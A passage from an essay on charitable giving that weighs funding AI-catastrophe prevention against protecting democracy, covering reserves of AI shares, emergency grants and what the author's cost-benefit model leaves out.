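In September The Next Web pointed out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of AI companies. A law that halted the training of new models could cause AI shares held in reserve to crash just as donors wanted to pay for enforcing it. Donors who want a reserve for either cause should sell some of their AI shares as soon as they can.

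A sensible plan for democracy work would be to give most of the money early, as steady funding over several years, and keep a smaller part in cash for emergencies. A donor with cash ready in early 2025 could have kept experienced groups abroad open when American aid stopped. Emergency money works best when somebody can approve a grant within days, which few large foundations can do.

### What the model leaves out

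In the model, democracy either holds or fails, with no place specified. If only American democracy failed, many other democracies would remain, so a donor concerned only with the United States should probably use a higher *w* than one who fears a worldwide dictatorship. Every catastrophe in the model also ends all value, although many disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild.

It lets democratic failure affect the chance of catastrophe but leaves out effects in the other direction. A severe pandemic short of catastrophe, for example, could give a government an excuse to postpone elections, so preventing pandemics may also protect democracy.

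Some projects change the probabilities of both catastrophe and democratic failure. Expert staff for a congressional committee could lower both. A law that let a president block any AI model might lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point but raise that of democratic failure by five. In the baseline case, the law would do slight harm overall, because it would gain 0.94 and lose 1.10.

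The model also leaves out any third use for the money. Karnofsky didn't expect returns to diminish much for cash transfers to the world's poor, which could absorb far more money than either cause. A donor who can't find another good project in AI safety or democracy can still give to GiveDirectly.
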